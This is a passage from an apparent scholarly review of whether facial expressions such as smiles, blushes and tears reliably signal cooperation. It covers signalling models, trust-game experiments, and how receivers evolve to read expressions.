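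Legibility does benefit the sender directly when the two sides want nearly the same thing. A baby whose hungry cry differs from its tired cry is more likely to get fed when it is hungry. Between strangers, weak control benefits the sender only if others can see that he has it. The same was true in Hoffman and colleagues' envelope game, where the helper gained from not looking only because her partner would have noticed if she had. A man who blushes whenever he mispronounces a word, for example, shows everyone present that he can't control his face, and they may trust it later when more is at stake. This is close to Frank's idea of a reputation for blushing, but it works among acquaintances, so it doesn't help Rose, who has only just met Bill.

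### A model of the costly smile

Control can also be weak because a convincing performance takes effort. A formal model of smiling uses this idea in a trust game where Rose can send Bill a stake that triples on the way. Bill can keep everything, return the original stake, or split the enlarged sum equally. In the model, half of all people are high reciprocators. Compared with the other half, the low reciprocators, they get more satisfaction from returning at least the stake and are more likely to be generous enough to split.

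Bill smiles before Rose decides. The quality *g* of his smile depends on his effort *e* and on chance. The crucial assumption is that any given effort costs a high reciprocator less than a low one, *c*<sub>H</sub>(*e*) < *c*<sub>L</sub>(*e*). High reciprocators therefore try harder. If *f*(*g* | *e*) is the probability density of a smile of quality *g* given effort *e*, Rose should believe that Bill is a high reciprocator with probability

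1 / [1 + *f*(*g* | *e*<sub>L</sub>)/*f*(*g* | *e*<sub>H</sub>)].

Better smiles are relatively more common among people who try harder, so this probability rises with *g*.

For illustration, suppose people behave as follows when the stake is 1:

| | Splits equally | Returns the stake | Keeps everything | Average return to Rose | Average left for Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reciprocator | 40% | 54% | 6% | 1.14 | 1.86 |
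| Low reciprocator | 10% | 54% | 36% | 0.69 | 2.31 |

Rose gains 0.14 on average by trusting a high reciprocator and loses 0.31 by trusting a low one, so she should send the money only if she is more than 69% sure that Bill is a high reciprocator. If she starts out 50% sure, his smile must be more than 2.2 times as common among high reciprocators as among low ones to persuade her. A larger stake gives both types more reason to smile well, but it also makes Rose more cautious, because Bill's temptation to keep the money grows while his satisfaction from reciprocating stays fixed. If the stake doubles and people's preferences stay the same, even high reciprocators return only 0.84 on average for each unit she sends, so she should not send the money however Bill smiles.

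Direct evidence is missing that smiling is harder or riskier for low reciprocators than for high reciprocators. Narrowing the eyes reduces the field of vision, which could be dangerous in bad company, but this affects both types and so cannot explain a difference between them. Mood is a better candidate, because Duchenne smiles seem to come more easily to people who feel positive and inclined to share. However, a cheat who is about to triple his money may also feel wonderful. The article in Emotion Researcher makes this point with a used-car salesman whose Duchenne smiles help him swindle nearly every customer.

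The step from partner to sender is also weaker than it looks. In the model, high reciprocators value being trusted at least as much as low reciprocators do, because they enjoy reciprocating. But selection depends on material payoffs, and a successful smile earns low reciprocators more, 2.31 against 1.86. The difference in effort between the two types would have to be large enough to make up for this. The model takes the two types as given and does not explain how high reciprocators survive. It does show that a smile can be partly deliberate and still informative, provided the difference in effort exists. That difference might have come from a display that was already hard to fake for some unrelated reason.

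### Inner experience as a code

In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, Bidner and Francois propose that experience itself is hard to fake. They ask why people have an inner life at all, when a creature could apparently do everything useful without one. They suggest that experiences work like labels the brain attaches to its own activity, and that cooperators and non-cooperators attach different ones. A cooperator who has cheated may feel guilty, sleep badly, avoid people's eyes and want to confess. If asked about it, she only has to describe what happened to her. A non-cooperator has to work out what he should have felt, then keep his story consistent when questioned by people who have felt it. The richer a cooperator's inner life is, the more a faker has to learn, so rich experience should deter fakers in a way that a green beard could not.

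Three conditions have to hold. Experience must be private, since otherwise people could read each other's type and would need no code. Faking must be difficult enough to deter some cheats but not all, because without fakers nothing would justify the energy a rich inner life uses. For faking to persist, a cheat must also gain more than a cooperator does from meeting a cooperator instead of a defector. The cap game just misses this condition because both gain 4, with a cooperator's payoff rising from 0 to 4 and a defector's from 2 to 6. If a defector's payoff from meeting a cooperator were 7, the condition would hold.

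Unlike the argument about editable states, this proposal gives the sender a clear benefit, since a cooperator with more to report finds better partners. But the process is hard to start. Bidner and Francois accept that every small increase in complexity has to bring a net benefit, and that evolution may stall at the first one. They also say that a cooperator who could report only "I feel bad" would be easy to copy. So the first step, on which all the others depend, offers the least protection. It would also need listeners who already recognised the feeling and rewarded people for reporting it.

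A cheat does not always have to learn the code from outside. Like other falsebeards, he may have inherited the cooperators' display, which here means all their guilt, and cheat anyway. If he does have to learn the code, he can pick up a good deal of it by listening to other people talk about their consciences. It is also unclear why the labels have to be felt. Adolphs treats emotions as functional states that are conceptually independent of conscious experience, and a brain that recorded such states without feeling them could presumably give the same answers. Bidner and Francois may have explained why cooperators would have complicated emotional states, but not why having those states feels like anything.

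### Displays as tools for influencing others

Crivelli and Fridlund, in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, reject the assumption in all these accounts that a person's state shapes the face, even imperfectly. In their view, a smile is an invitation to play or be friends, a pout is a request for help and a scowl is pressure to submit, whatever the person making the face feels. They attribute the fleeting expressions that basic emotion theorists regard as leaked emotion to a conflict between two tactics, as when someone is torn between apologising and brazening it out.

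Some of their evidence comes from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Western researchers usually treat a wide-eyed, gasping face as the expression of fear, but Trobrianders understand it as a threat. For more than a century, their carvings have shown flying witches threatening villagers with this face. Other evidence comes from watching when people smile. Bowlers smiled when they turned to face their friends, not when they made a strike. In a study of judo medal matches, only about 20% of the winners gave the expected happy smile at the end, and interacting with the audience predicted a smile. In a laboratory experiment, people opened a door and found a bright green furnished room where there had been a bare corridor. Those with a friend looked more surprised than those alone or with a stranger, but they did not report feeling more surprised.

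People also make facial expressions when they are alone. Crivelli and Fridlund reply that someone who is physically alone may still be addressing an audience, such as an absent friend, a god or a faulty vending machine. An infant crying in an empty room is signaling to anyone who might come.

If they are right, Rose should stop looking for signs of what Bill really feels. According to the article in Emotion Researcher, a display's reliability is a moving average of how well that person's displays have predicted his behaviour in similar situations. Rose has no such average for a man she has just met. She can fall back on what people generally do after smiling like that, but if smiles are flexible tools, nothing stops Bill from using one to get her cap. The article also claims that natural selection acts on displays and not on the machinery that produces them, but a mutation can alter a display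 only by altering something that produces it. If that machinery has other uses, as the flinch does, those uses limit how the display can evolve.

### How far the face follows the state

In a 2026 issue of *Philosophical Transactions B* on emotional expression, Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 neuroscience articles on how people produce facial expressions. In most of them, participants posed, copied someone else's face, or had the expression induced by external stimulation. Only 10 examined expressions that arose from an emotion the person was feeling. These suggest that people's expressions don't always match their feelings, that people sometimes show the opposite of what they feel for social reasons, and that the prefrontal cortex may regulate expressions even when the person is unaware of it. These findings count against the view that expressions are an automatic readout of emotion, but they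 hardly test Crivelli and Fridlund's main claim, because participants were alone in nine of the 10 studies and interacted with a virtual character in the tenth.

Lee and colleagues also revisit an old experiment by Landis, who provoked real reactions with smells, music and electric shocks and compared the resulting expressions with posed ones. The real expressions varied widely between people, and the posed ones looked more like what people consider typical. This supports Crivelli and Fridlund, because it suggests that the standard faces of fear or disgust are partly conventional.

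Adolphs makes the better case that expressions are a readout of emotion. Fridlund objects that nobody can define emotion well enough to say that it causes facial expressions, but Adolphs offers workable criteria that do not mention feelings. By these criteria, an emotion is a central state that many different stimuli can trigger, that varies in strength and that outlasts its trigger. In vertebrates it also depends on identifiable circuits below the cortex. However, these circuits do not give each state its own facial expression. Fear can make the same animal hide, run or fight, and some of the circuits' activity stops visible movement altogether, so an observer cannot conclude that a motionless animal is calm. Adolphs also concentrates on defence and aggression, where the evidence is strongest, and both are very different from goodwill towards a stranger.

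Nikolic and colleagues argue against treating expressions as purely communicative. They point out that people wrinkle their noses at a bad smell in an empty room, and that company often dampens negative expressions. Company also changes what people feel, so someone who smiles more among friends may be enjoying himself more. This last point is a fair objection to the bowling evidence but not to the green room evidence, where reported surprise stayed the same. Crivelli and Fridlund can explain the wrinkled nose by supposing an imaginary audience, but a theory that can do this for every solitary expression risks ruling nothing out. Nikolic and colleagues add that people blind from birth spontaneously make facial expressions similar to those of sighted people. This shows that people need not learn the expressions by watching others, but it leaves open whether they are readouts, because an evolved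 tool would not need to be learned either.

Nikolic and colleagues give the most likely account, in which the face reflects the mental state but people regulate it to varying degrees. Rose only needs to know whether a man who plans to keep his cap can make the face of a man who plans to hand it over. If the face is a smile, he often can. Crivelli and Fridlund's evidence is almost all about facial muscles, however, so it has little bearing on blushing. Blushing may have stayed outside voluntary control only because ancestors who could control the blood vessels in their cheeks never appeared, or gained too little from that ability for it to spread.

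## Whether human expressions predict and increase cooperation

Smiles can help Rose predict who will cooperate even though cheats can fake them, because many cheats may not bother to, or may do it badly. To test whether smiles predict cooperation, researchers have to compare people's expressions with what they do next. Whether smiles increase trust is a separate question, because people may trust a smile that doesn't predict cooperation. If cooperators and defectors smile equally often and Rose accepts only strangers who smile, smiling gets people accepted, but she picks cooperators no more often than if she chose at random.

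### Smiles before a single decision

Reed and colleagues filmed people talking before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and coded their facial movements from the video. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) reports that players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, both for Duchenne smiles, which crinkle the eyes, and for other smiles. The people who received the smiles were not clearly more likely to cooperate. However, *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* reports that they cooperated less with players who said they would cooperate but showed more negative expressions.

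Reed and DeScioli suggest that receivers either doubted the smiles or believed them and saw a chance to exploit a cooperator. Any selfish player who believed a smile would exploit the cooperator, because defection is the dominant strategy, so a prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of how smiles affect receivers.

*Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation* (Deng, Hosseini and colleagues, 2023) measured how cooperative people were before they met their partners. Ninety students in Tokyo each had 150 yen, about $1.31, and could give any part of it to another player, who received double that amount. They first played with someone they believed to be an unseen experimenter. Then they talked to a stranger of the same sex for ten minutes and played again with that person. The researchers coded the last five minutes of conversation second by second and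 found Duchenne smiles 16% of the time.

Students who showed more Duchenne smiles gave more to their partners, but the correlation was only about 0.24. A student who was one standard deviation above average in smiling gave about 11 yen more. When the analysis controlled for how much students had given before the conversation, smiling no longer detectably predicted how much they gave.

This result alone doesn't support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that researchers should reconsider the Duchenne smile as a signal of cooperative intent. If smiles are informative because cooperative people smile more, they should add little for an observer who already knows how cooperative someone is. They could still inform Rose, who cannot see what Bill gave to an unseen stranger ten minutes earlier. The students who had given more before the conversation did smile more during it.

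The results for receivers are worse for the hypothesis. How much students gave did not detectably depend on how much their partners had smiled or how closely their partners' smiles followed their own. Deng, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperativeness as a Personality Trait and Its Impact on Cooperative Behavior*, similarly found that smiles combined with a direct gaze did not explain why cooperative students gave more. But the participants were the same 90 students, so this isn't an independent replication.

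*Dynamically engaged smiling predicts cooperation above and beyond average smiling levels* (Danvers and Shiota, 2018) studied 123 pairs of strangers who talked and then played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. People were more likely to cooperate with partners whose smiles had responded to their own. Danvers and Shiota argue that smiling at the right moments takes attention, which would make it harder to fake than smiling a lot. Deng and colleagues applied the same method to their 45 pairs and found an effect in the same direction that could easily have been chance, but with so few pairs they could have missed a modest effect.

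### Smiles made to win trust

*Smiling is a Costly Signal of Cooperation Opportunities* (Centorrino, Djemai and colleagues, 2011) tests the model in which a convincing smile takes effort. In its experiment, the senders always had a reason to deceive, whereas those in the earlier conversations sometimes had none. The researchers filmed 84 people in Toulouse, who each made two clips of about 15 seconds to persuade a stranger to send money. They all used the same short script, with their own name, age and occupation. Then 198 students in Lyon watched some of the clips, decided whether to send money to each person, and rated how genuine the smiles looked. The stakes were €4 or €8, and the rest of the game was the same as in the model.

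In the experiment reported in *Honest signaling in trust interactions* (Centorrino, Djemaï and colleagues, 2015), students were more likely to send money to people whose smiles looked genuine. An increase of one standard deviation in how genuine a smile looked raised the probability of sending by about 7%. People with more genuine-looking smiles also returned more on average. The working paper put the sender's gain at about €0.30 for each standard deviation, while the published version gives about $1.30 over the two trials, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on how it is calculated.

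It is less clear that the smiles revealed who was unselfish. People playing for €8 smiled more convincingly than people playing for €4, and students trusted them more, but fewer of them returned anything. Those who did had more to share. An equal split of a tripled €8 leaves the sender €4 better off, compared with €2 for a tripled €4. Genuine-looking smiles had a statistically significant link with the size of the pot but not with unselfish behaviour, so they helped senders find larger possible gains.

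The ratings may also have measured more than smiles. People who seemed intelligent got higher ratings for genuineness, and men with beards got lower ones. A general impression of likeability could have influenced both the ratings and the decision to send money.

Most senders would have earned more by trusting more often. In the first of their two decisions, 55% of recipients chose to split equally, 31% to return the stake and 14% to keep everything. A sender who trusted everyone would have got back about €1.14 for each euro sent, but students sent money only 37% of the time. An expression that persuaded them to send money more often could have increased their earnings even if it revealed nothing about the recipient.

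### Cooperators who frown more

Smiles may be only part of what distinguishes cooperators. In *Emotional expressivity as a signal of cooperation* (2010), Schug, Matsumoto and colleagues filmed 20 men at a Japanese university playing an ultimatum game over ¥1,000 (about $10). A computer first made each man two offers of ¥200, which he believed came from other people. The alternative to one offer was an equal split, and the alternative to the other was also unfair. Each man then chose whether to offer another player ¥500 or ¥200. Schug and colleagues counted the 11 who offered ¥500 as cooperators.

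While facing the unfair offers, the cooperators showed about five times as many expressions as the others. Each observation lasted only 15 to 25 seconds, so the rates below are per minute to make them easier to compare.

| Expression | Cooperators | Non-cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, disgust, fear, sadness or contempt | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Surprise or a non-Duchenne smile | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Duchenne smile | 1.9 | 0.4 |
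| Total | 10.6 | 2.1 |

The difference in total expressiveness was large, accounting for 36% of the variation between the men that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.36). This value rose to 0.59 when Schug and colleagues compared only the eight men who were cooperative both in the game and on a separate measure of concern for others with the eight who were uncooperative on both. That comparison excludes men who may have offered ¥500 only because they expected the other player to reject a smaller offer.

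Schug and colleagues argue that general expressiveness is harder to fake than a smile, because a cheat would have to show the right emotion at the right moment and hide his annoyance when a victim got away. They also suggest that expressiveness may lead to honesty, rather than the reverse, because expressive people learn that they make poor cheats. The two traits would then be linked without any gene that causes both, but only as long as other people were good at reading faces.

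The experiment tests neither idea directly. The men were alone, with no reason to hide anything and no partner who could see them. Only 20 men took part, all from one university, so the true difference could be much smaller. Each man had also just received two unfair offers when he made his own, and those who had been visibly upset may have been reluctant to do the same to someone else. If so, the expressions would predict fairness in the next few minutes better than fairness in general.

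### What the eye muscle adds

Interest in the Duchenne smile rests partly on evidence that it accompanies enjoyment. For *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen filmed people watching films alone. People made Duchenne smiles more often during pleasant films than unpleasant ones, and these smiles went with reports of enjoyment, while other smiles did not.

Estimates of how many people can produce the eye movement on purpose vary widely. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* cites an older estimate of 20%, but *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* reports that a later experiment by Gosselin and colleagues found 60% of adults could do it. When Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to act out real or pretended pleasure, 28% of the smiles included the eye movement, according to the British Psychological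 Society. For pretended pleasure, such as gratitude for an unwanted present, the share was still 24%.

If 28% of posed smiles have crinkled eyes, the crinkle can still be useful evidence. Suppose it appears in 80% of felt smiles, which would make it nearly three times as common in felt smiles as in posed ones. If Rose thought a smile had a 50% chance of being felt, seeing the crinkle would raise her estimate to 74%. But students with nothing at stake are probably worse at posing than experienced cheats.

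*Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 751 smiles from 136 people during tasks meant to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or pain. The data contradicted most of the standard hypotheses about the Duchenne smile or supported them only weakly. Tightening around the eyes, the marker of a Duchenne smile, did give some information about positive emotion, but other features of the smile already provided it, and the marker's meaning depended heavily on the situation.

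Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, argue that Duchenne smiles evolved to advertise lasting happiness and that unhappy people find them hard to produce. *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* replies that the studies they cite are mostly inconclusive or misread, and that no single experiment shows that Duchenne smiles indicate only felt positive emotion.

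Even if Sheldon and colleagues were right, Rose would still have a problem, because happiness isn't goodwill. Schug and colleagues describe an experiment in which preschool children played a prisoner's dilemma. Duchenne smiles predicted conciliatory behaviour, but they also appeared on children who had just cheated their partners. In another experiment that Schug and colleagues cite, Duchenne smiles accompanied generosity while friends were sharing money, but not while people were waiting for the session to start. Whether a smile predicts cooperation seems to depend at least as much on the situation as on the muscle used.

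Culture may also matter. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* cites evidence that people in Japan rely more on the eyes to judge emotion and people in the United States more on the mouth. The Tokyo students, about two-thirds of them Japanese, did not show the especially strong influence of Duchenne smiles that one would expect from this difference.

### Displays that experimenters control

Experimenters can better isolate an expression's effect on receivers by choosing the expression themselves. In *The value of a smile* (Centorrino and colleagues), 120 people played a one-shot trust game after seeing a photograph, and they trusted smiling models 68% of the time and unsmiling ones 55% of the time. Each model appeared with both expressions, so participants could not use the smile to tell which models deserved trust. *Facial dynamics as indicators of trustworthiness and cooperative behavior*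 (Krumhuber, Manstead and colleagues, 2007) used animated faces that differed only in the timing of the smile, and participants rated the faces with authentic-looking smiles as more trustworthy. *Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner’s Dilemma game* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2017) found that participants were more willing to cooperate with smiling partners than with angry-looking ones, though this does not show whether smiling increased cooperation or anger reduced it.

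Receivers therefore respond to smiles, at least in photographs and short clips. But if experimenters can produce this response by swapping photographs, a cheat can exploit it too. The experiments explain why Bill would want to smile, but they don't settle whether Rose should rely on his smile.

Reed and DeScioli describe a similar experiment on threats. Participants divided a dollar online with another player, who first sent a written demand and a short video. The other player was an actress trained to look either angry or neutral. When she demanded 70 cents, participants offered more if she looked angry, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 cents, which people often insist on anyway. This suggests that her anger made an implausible threat more believable, as the commitment theory of emotions predicts, and did not merely intimidate participants.

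However, the actress was following a script, so her anger didn't commit her to anything. It still got her more money. The experiment supports the theory's account of how receivers respond, but it also shows that a skilled performer can easily benefit from that response. Because the entire pot was worth a dollar, the experiment provides little evidence about situations where being wrong has serious consequences.

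Expressions have less influence when the partner's behaviour is clear. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada (2020) found that expressions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could raise or lower cooperation with a partner who played generously, but made no difference when the partner used an extortionate strategy.

### Blushes and tears after something has gone wrong

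Blushing is a better test of involuntary expression than smiling. Dijk and others have studied whether it helps people regain trust. *Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Concomitants of Facial Blushing during Everyday Social Encounters* (aan het Rot, Moskowitz and de Jong, 2015) reviews laboratory research in which observers were more forgiving of someone who blushed after an accident such as spilling coffee. Observers were also less likely to see a serious transgression as intentional if the person blushed, and more willing to trust someone who blushed after betraying them.

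Real blushes are hard to produce on demand, so laboratory studies have mostly used imagined ones, often in written stories. Someone who reads in a story that a thief blushed knows that he is ashamed, and may forgive him because of that knowledge. An observer who saw only a red face might be less sure that he was ashamed.

aan het Rot and colleagues therefore studied blushing in everyday life. For two weeks, 128 first-year psychology students in Groningen filled in a form soon after each conversation of at least five minutes. The analysis covered about 7,000 face-to-face encounters. Students reported blushing in 8% of theirs on average, but the range was from none to 45%, and a quarter of the students never reported a blush.

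Students felt more embarrassed, more exposed and generally worse when they blushed. They did not see the other person as friendlier than in encounters without a blush, or report behaving more agreeably or submissively themselves. Students who often blushed saw others as less friendly, whether or not they were blushing at the time. Blushing was also more common with romantic partners than with friends, which does not suggest that getting caught cheating is its main everyday cause.

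This is some evidence against the idea that blushing generally wins people over, but it doesn't refute the laboratory findings. Suppose partners rate an ordinary conversation 7 for friendliness, an embarrassing mistake lowers the rating to 5, and a blush raises it back to 7. Encounters with and without blushes would then get the same rating, even though the blush fully repaired the damage. A proper test would compare similar mistakes with and without a blush. The students also reported their own blushes and guessed at their partners' attitudes, and a person may blush without noticing or feel hot without turning red.

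There is even less evidence on tears. According to *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli*, there is less research on genuine sadness than on happiness. People can tell genuine sadness from posed sadness about as well as they can for happiness, but this does not show that a crying person is more trustworthy or that people would trust him with money. Tears could lead others to help someone in trouble even if they are not evidence that he keeps his agreements.

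### Taking the face away

These experiments can show that expression is useful in a particular setting, if smiling people cooperate more or receive more trust there, but they can't show that cooperation needs it. To show that, an experimenter would have to remove expression and find that cooperation failed.

*Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (Oudah and Wooders, 2026) comes closest to this. At New York University Abu Dhabi, 172 students played a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner for at least 30 rounds. Each player earned 60 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned nothing. Half the students saw a cartoon face that displayed their partner's expression live, as classified by software from a webcam, and the other half saw no face.

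A typical student cooperated about 76% of the time with the cartoon faces and 67% without them, according to the paper's statistical model. Most of the difference came after somebody had defected, when students who saw faces were more likely to return to cooperation. Oudah and Wooders suggest that a sad face after a defection looks like remorse and makes the other player more forgiving. However, neither player's joy clearly predicts cooperation in the model that also includes both players' previous moves, which are by far the strongest predictors.

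The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported significance implies. The researchers ran the two conditions about five months apart, so the students may have differed in other ways. The model has 86 player IDs for 172 people, which suggests that it treated pairs of people from different conditions as the same person, making the result look too precise. Given the model's estimate of how much people vary, the standard error should be about 0.2 or more, not the reported 0.07. The effect of 0.47 would then be only borderline significant, and even less significant if partners tend to behave alike, as they usually do in repeated games.

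Even if the effect were solid, it would not show that involuntary expression was the cause. During setup, students made several faces on request so the experimenters could check that the software detected them, so the cartoon could evidently display posed expressions. Students without the cartoon also saw no sign of a live partner. A third group that saw an unchanging neutral face would have separated the effect of expression from the effect of seeing a partner.

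Other comparisons do not isolate the effect of facial expressions on cooperation. The Tokyo students gave 57% of their money to an unseen person and 75% to someone they had talked to, but the conversation added words, a voice and some acquaintance as well as a face. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* isolates one part of a smile by comparing photographs of patients before and after botulinum toxin treatment for wrinkles around the eyes. However, participants only rated the posed smiles, so the study measured impressions and not cooperation. People can also repair trust without seeing each other's faces. *Predictable and predictive emotions* describes anonymous people who betrayed a partner's trust and often regained it with promises and apologies.

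With faces removed, the Abu Dhabi students still cooperated in most rounds, and the Tokyo students gave an unseen person more than half their money. Expression may have helped both groups, but neither needed it to cooperate. The Abu Dhabi students could punish a defector in the next round, so their cooperation is weak evidence about one-shot encounters. The Tokyo students had no such chance, so their generosity is better evidence that strangers today can cooperate without reading each other's expressions, though it is little evidence of how such generosity evolved.

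## How receivers evolve to read expressions, and how well they do

Bill's facial expressions help Rose only if she can read them, so selection acts on that ability. It also acts on Bill's ability to mislead her, because once receivers respond to what they see in a face, senders gain by changing what it shows.

### An arms race between mind-reading and manipulation

The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described this contest in 1984. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so a rival that runs from bared teeth avoids injury. Krebs and Dawkins called this mind-reading. But once rivals run from bared teeth, a dog too weak to fight can scare them off by baring its own, which Krebs and Dawkins called manipulation. Selection then favours more sceptical rivals, and then dogs that also growl and raise their hair. Where interests conflict, Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to take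 more and more effort. Where both sides gain from the response, as when a predator recruits a partner for a hunt, they expected signals to shrink to "conspiratorial whispers", because the receiver needs little persuading.

They offered no formal model, so Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, built one. A sender can see whether a hidden state is high or low, for example whether it has found food. It can send a signal at cost *C*<sub>S</sub>. The receiver sees only the signal and can respond at cost *C*<sub>R</sub>. If the state is high, a response is worth *P*<sub>S</sub> to the sender and *P*<sub>R</sub> to the receiver. Honest signalling is stable when

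*P*<sub>S</sub> > *C*<sub>S</sub> > 0 and *P*<sub>R</sub> > *C*<sub>R</sub> > 0,

so both sides have to gain. Noble also simulated evolving populations with *P*<sub>S</sub> and *P*<sub>R</sub> anywhere from −5 to 5, and stable communication appeared only where both gained.

When senders could put any amount of effort into a signal, high-effort signals evolved between partners with a common interest, where the sender gained a lot from a response and the receiver gained very little. Noble predicts, for example, that chicks should beg more loudly to their fathers than to their mothers in species where the father is often not the biological parent. Open conflict produced no arms race because receivers began to ignore the signals.

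The sender in this game doesn't care what the receiver does when the state is low, whereas Bill wants Rose's cap whatever he plans to do with his own. Noble tried a version in which senders always want a response, and communication broke down almost completely. It largely recovered when signaling in the low state reduced the sender's payoff by five times as much as signaling in the high state, which is consistent with the separating condition.

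Senders could exploit receivers in two other versions. In one, receivers had a separate reason to respond easily, such as using the same senses to find food. In the other, receivers adapted more slowly because their genes mutated a tenth as often as senders' genes. A similar contest can develop without evolution. In Schulz, Alon and colleagues' *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind*, artificial buyers and sellers learned by trial and error while modelling each other's reasoning. Buyers learned to hide what they wanted, and sellers learned to rely less on what buyers did.

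### Separate costs for signalling, hiding and reading

In Noble's model, the receiver sees every signal perfectly unless noise interferes. Sobkowicz (2018), in *Simulations of assortative matching*, makes accuracy itself something that agents pay for. Each agent is a cooperator or a defector and inherits a signal strength *s* and an error factor *e*, both between 0 and 1. A reader with error factor *e* correctly identifies an agent with signal strength *s* with probability

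1 − *e*(1 − *s*).

Cooperators benefit from a high *s* and defectors from a low one. Agents meet in pairs, and in the main version either can refuse to play and get nothing. At every encounter they incur these costs:

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| A cooperator's signal | σ*s* |
| A defector's camouflage | *f*σ(1 − *s*), where *f* is at least 1 |
| Reading the other agent | ρ(1/*e* − 1) |

The constants σ and ρ scale the costs of signalling and reading, and *f* is how much harder it is to hide than to signal. Suppose a cooperator's signal strength is 0.5. A reader who makes no effort (*e* = 1) recognises her half the time. Cutting *e* to 0.5 raises the recognition rate to 75% and costs ρ. Cutting *e* to 0.1 raises the rate to 95% and costs 9ρ, so the last 20 percentage points cost eight times as much as the first 25.

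Cooperators took over when hiding greatly reduced an agent's payoff or reading reduced it only slightly. Defectors took over when reading greatly reduced an agent's payoff or when exploiting someone yielded a much higher payoff than cooperating. Between these extremes, small changes had large effects. One simulated population of 1,000 agents settled into a steady mixture with ρ = 0.2, but with ρ = 0.3 and everything else the same, cooperators dominated for long periods and then disappeared.

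The cooperators died out because most of them had lost the ability to recognise defectors. When nearly everyone cooperates, an agent that spends resources on spotting defectors does worse than one that trusts everybody, so the ability declines. The few defectors that survive are the hardest to detect. Cooperators survived four invasions because enough of them could still recognise a defector. By the fifth, hardly any could, and within 14 rounds of selection the whole population consisted of defectors. Defection was then stable, because the occasional mutant cooperator could not both avoid defectors and find another cooperator.

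Frank's cooperators also stop checking when defectors are rare, but his population returns to 75% cooperators because they decide each time whether to check and can start again as soon as checking is worthwhile. Sobkowicz's agents inherit their vigilance, so a population that has lost it must wait for vigilant agents to multiply. Human suspicion is presumably a mixture of the two, since people can become warier after being cheated but can't quickly get better at reading faces.

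Sobkowicz suggests that high cooperation in real societies might be a long temporary phase of this kind. However, the model favours hidden defectors in one respect. When *s* is 0 and *e* is 1, the reader is always wrong, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

### Human perception of intentions, gaze and colour

If human ancestors went through such a contest, it may have left traces in how people perceive one another. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby proposed that the human mind includes a specialised ability to detect cheats. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes this ability as applying rules of the form "if you accept a benefit from me, you must satisfy my requirement". The main evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards might each represent a person, with one side showing whether they took a benefit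 and the other whether they met the requirement. The visible sides show one person who took the benefit, one who did not, one who met the requirement and one who did not. To find out whether anyone has broken the rule, one must turn over the first and last cards. According to *Adaptive Memory*, people generally do badly at this kind of puzzle but do well when breaking the rule would be cheating.

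In *Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010), Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby propose that people detect cheaters by tracking intentions as well as broken rules. Someone who fails to return a favor by accident will probably return the next one, but someone who meant to keep the benefit will probably do it again. Consistent with this, people are better at detecting violations that would be intentional than ones that would be accidental. If the proposal is right, receivers have reason to look for signs of intention, and an involuntary expression could be one.

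However, the selection task gives people written facts about who took what and tests whether they know which ones matter. It doesn't test whether they can see an intention in a face. The evidence for a specialised ability is also mixed. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys, 2013) found that people spotted cheats just as well while a second task occupied their minds, which suggests that the process is automatic. But *Trustworthy Tricksters* cites memory studies in which people remembered whoever had surprised them. Where most players cheated, people remembered the trustworthy ones especially well, which a system devoted to cheats would not obviously do.

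Kobayashi and Kohshima reported in *Unique morphology of the human eye* (1997) that humans, unlike other primates, have a large visible area of white around the iris. Tomasello, Hare and colleagues (2007) proposed that white eyes evolved because they let cooperating partners see where each other is looking. When an experimenter looked up, great apes mostly followed the direction of the head, while human infants mostly followed the eyes.

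Later measurements have weakened the claim that human eyes are unique. Perea-García, Kret and colleagues (2019) found that chimpanzees' eyes also have strong contrast, with a pale iris against a dark surround. Caspar and colleagues (2021) compared humans, great apes and gibbons and found so much variation within and between species that they doubted the colouring had evolved for communication. However, Kano and colleagues (2022) found that both humans and chimpanzees could judge gaze direction more easily from eyes with a uniformly white surround, especially when the images were small or dim. This advantage does not show that white eyes evolved to make gaze easier to follow.

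Even if they did, Rose could learn from Bill's gaze what he is attending to, but not whether he will hand over his cap. Gaze could still matter in settings like the envelope game, where a partner wants to know whether a helper has looked at what they would lose by helping. But people can control their gaze much more easily than their blushing.

Seeing a blush depends on the receiver's colour vision. Most mammals have two types of colour-sensitive cone cell, while humans, apes and Old World monkeys have three. The traditional explanation is that the third type helps primates find ripe fruit or young leaves among green foliage. Changizi, Zhang and Shimojo (2006), in *Bare skin, blood and the evolution of primate colour vision*, proposed that it evolved for seeing changes in skin colour. They calculated that the sensitivities of two of the cone types are close to ideal for detecting changes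 in the oxygen level of blood under the skin. They also found that primates with three cone types tend to have bare faces.

Hiramatsu and colleagues (2017) tested part of this idea. They showed people pairs of photographs of the same female macaque, whose face changes colour when she is ready to mate, and asked which one showed her at that time. People did better with images that simulated normal three-cone vision than with images that simulated either two-cone vision or three cones with evenly spaced sensitivities, although even spacing would suit many other tasks.

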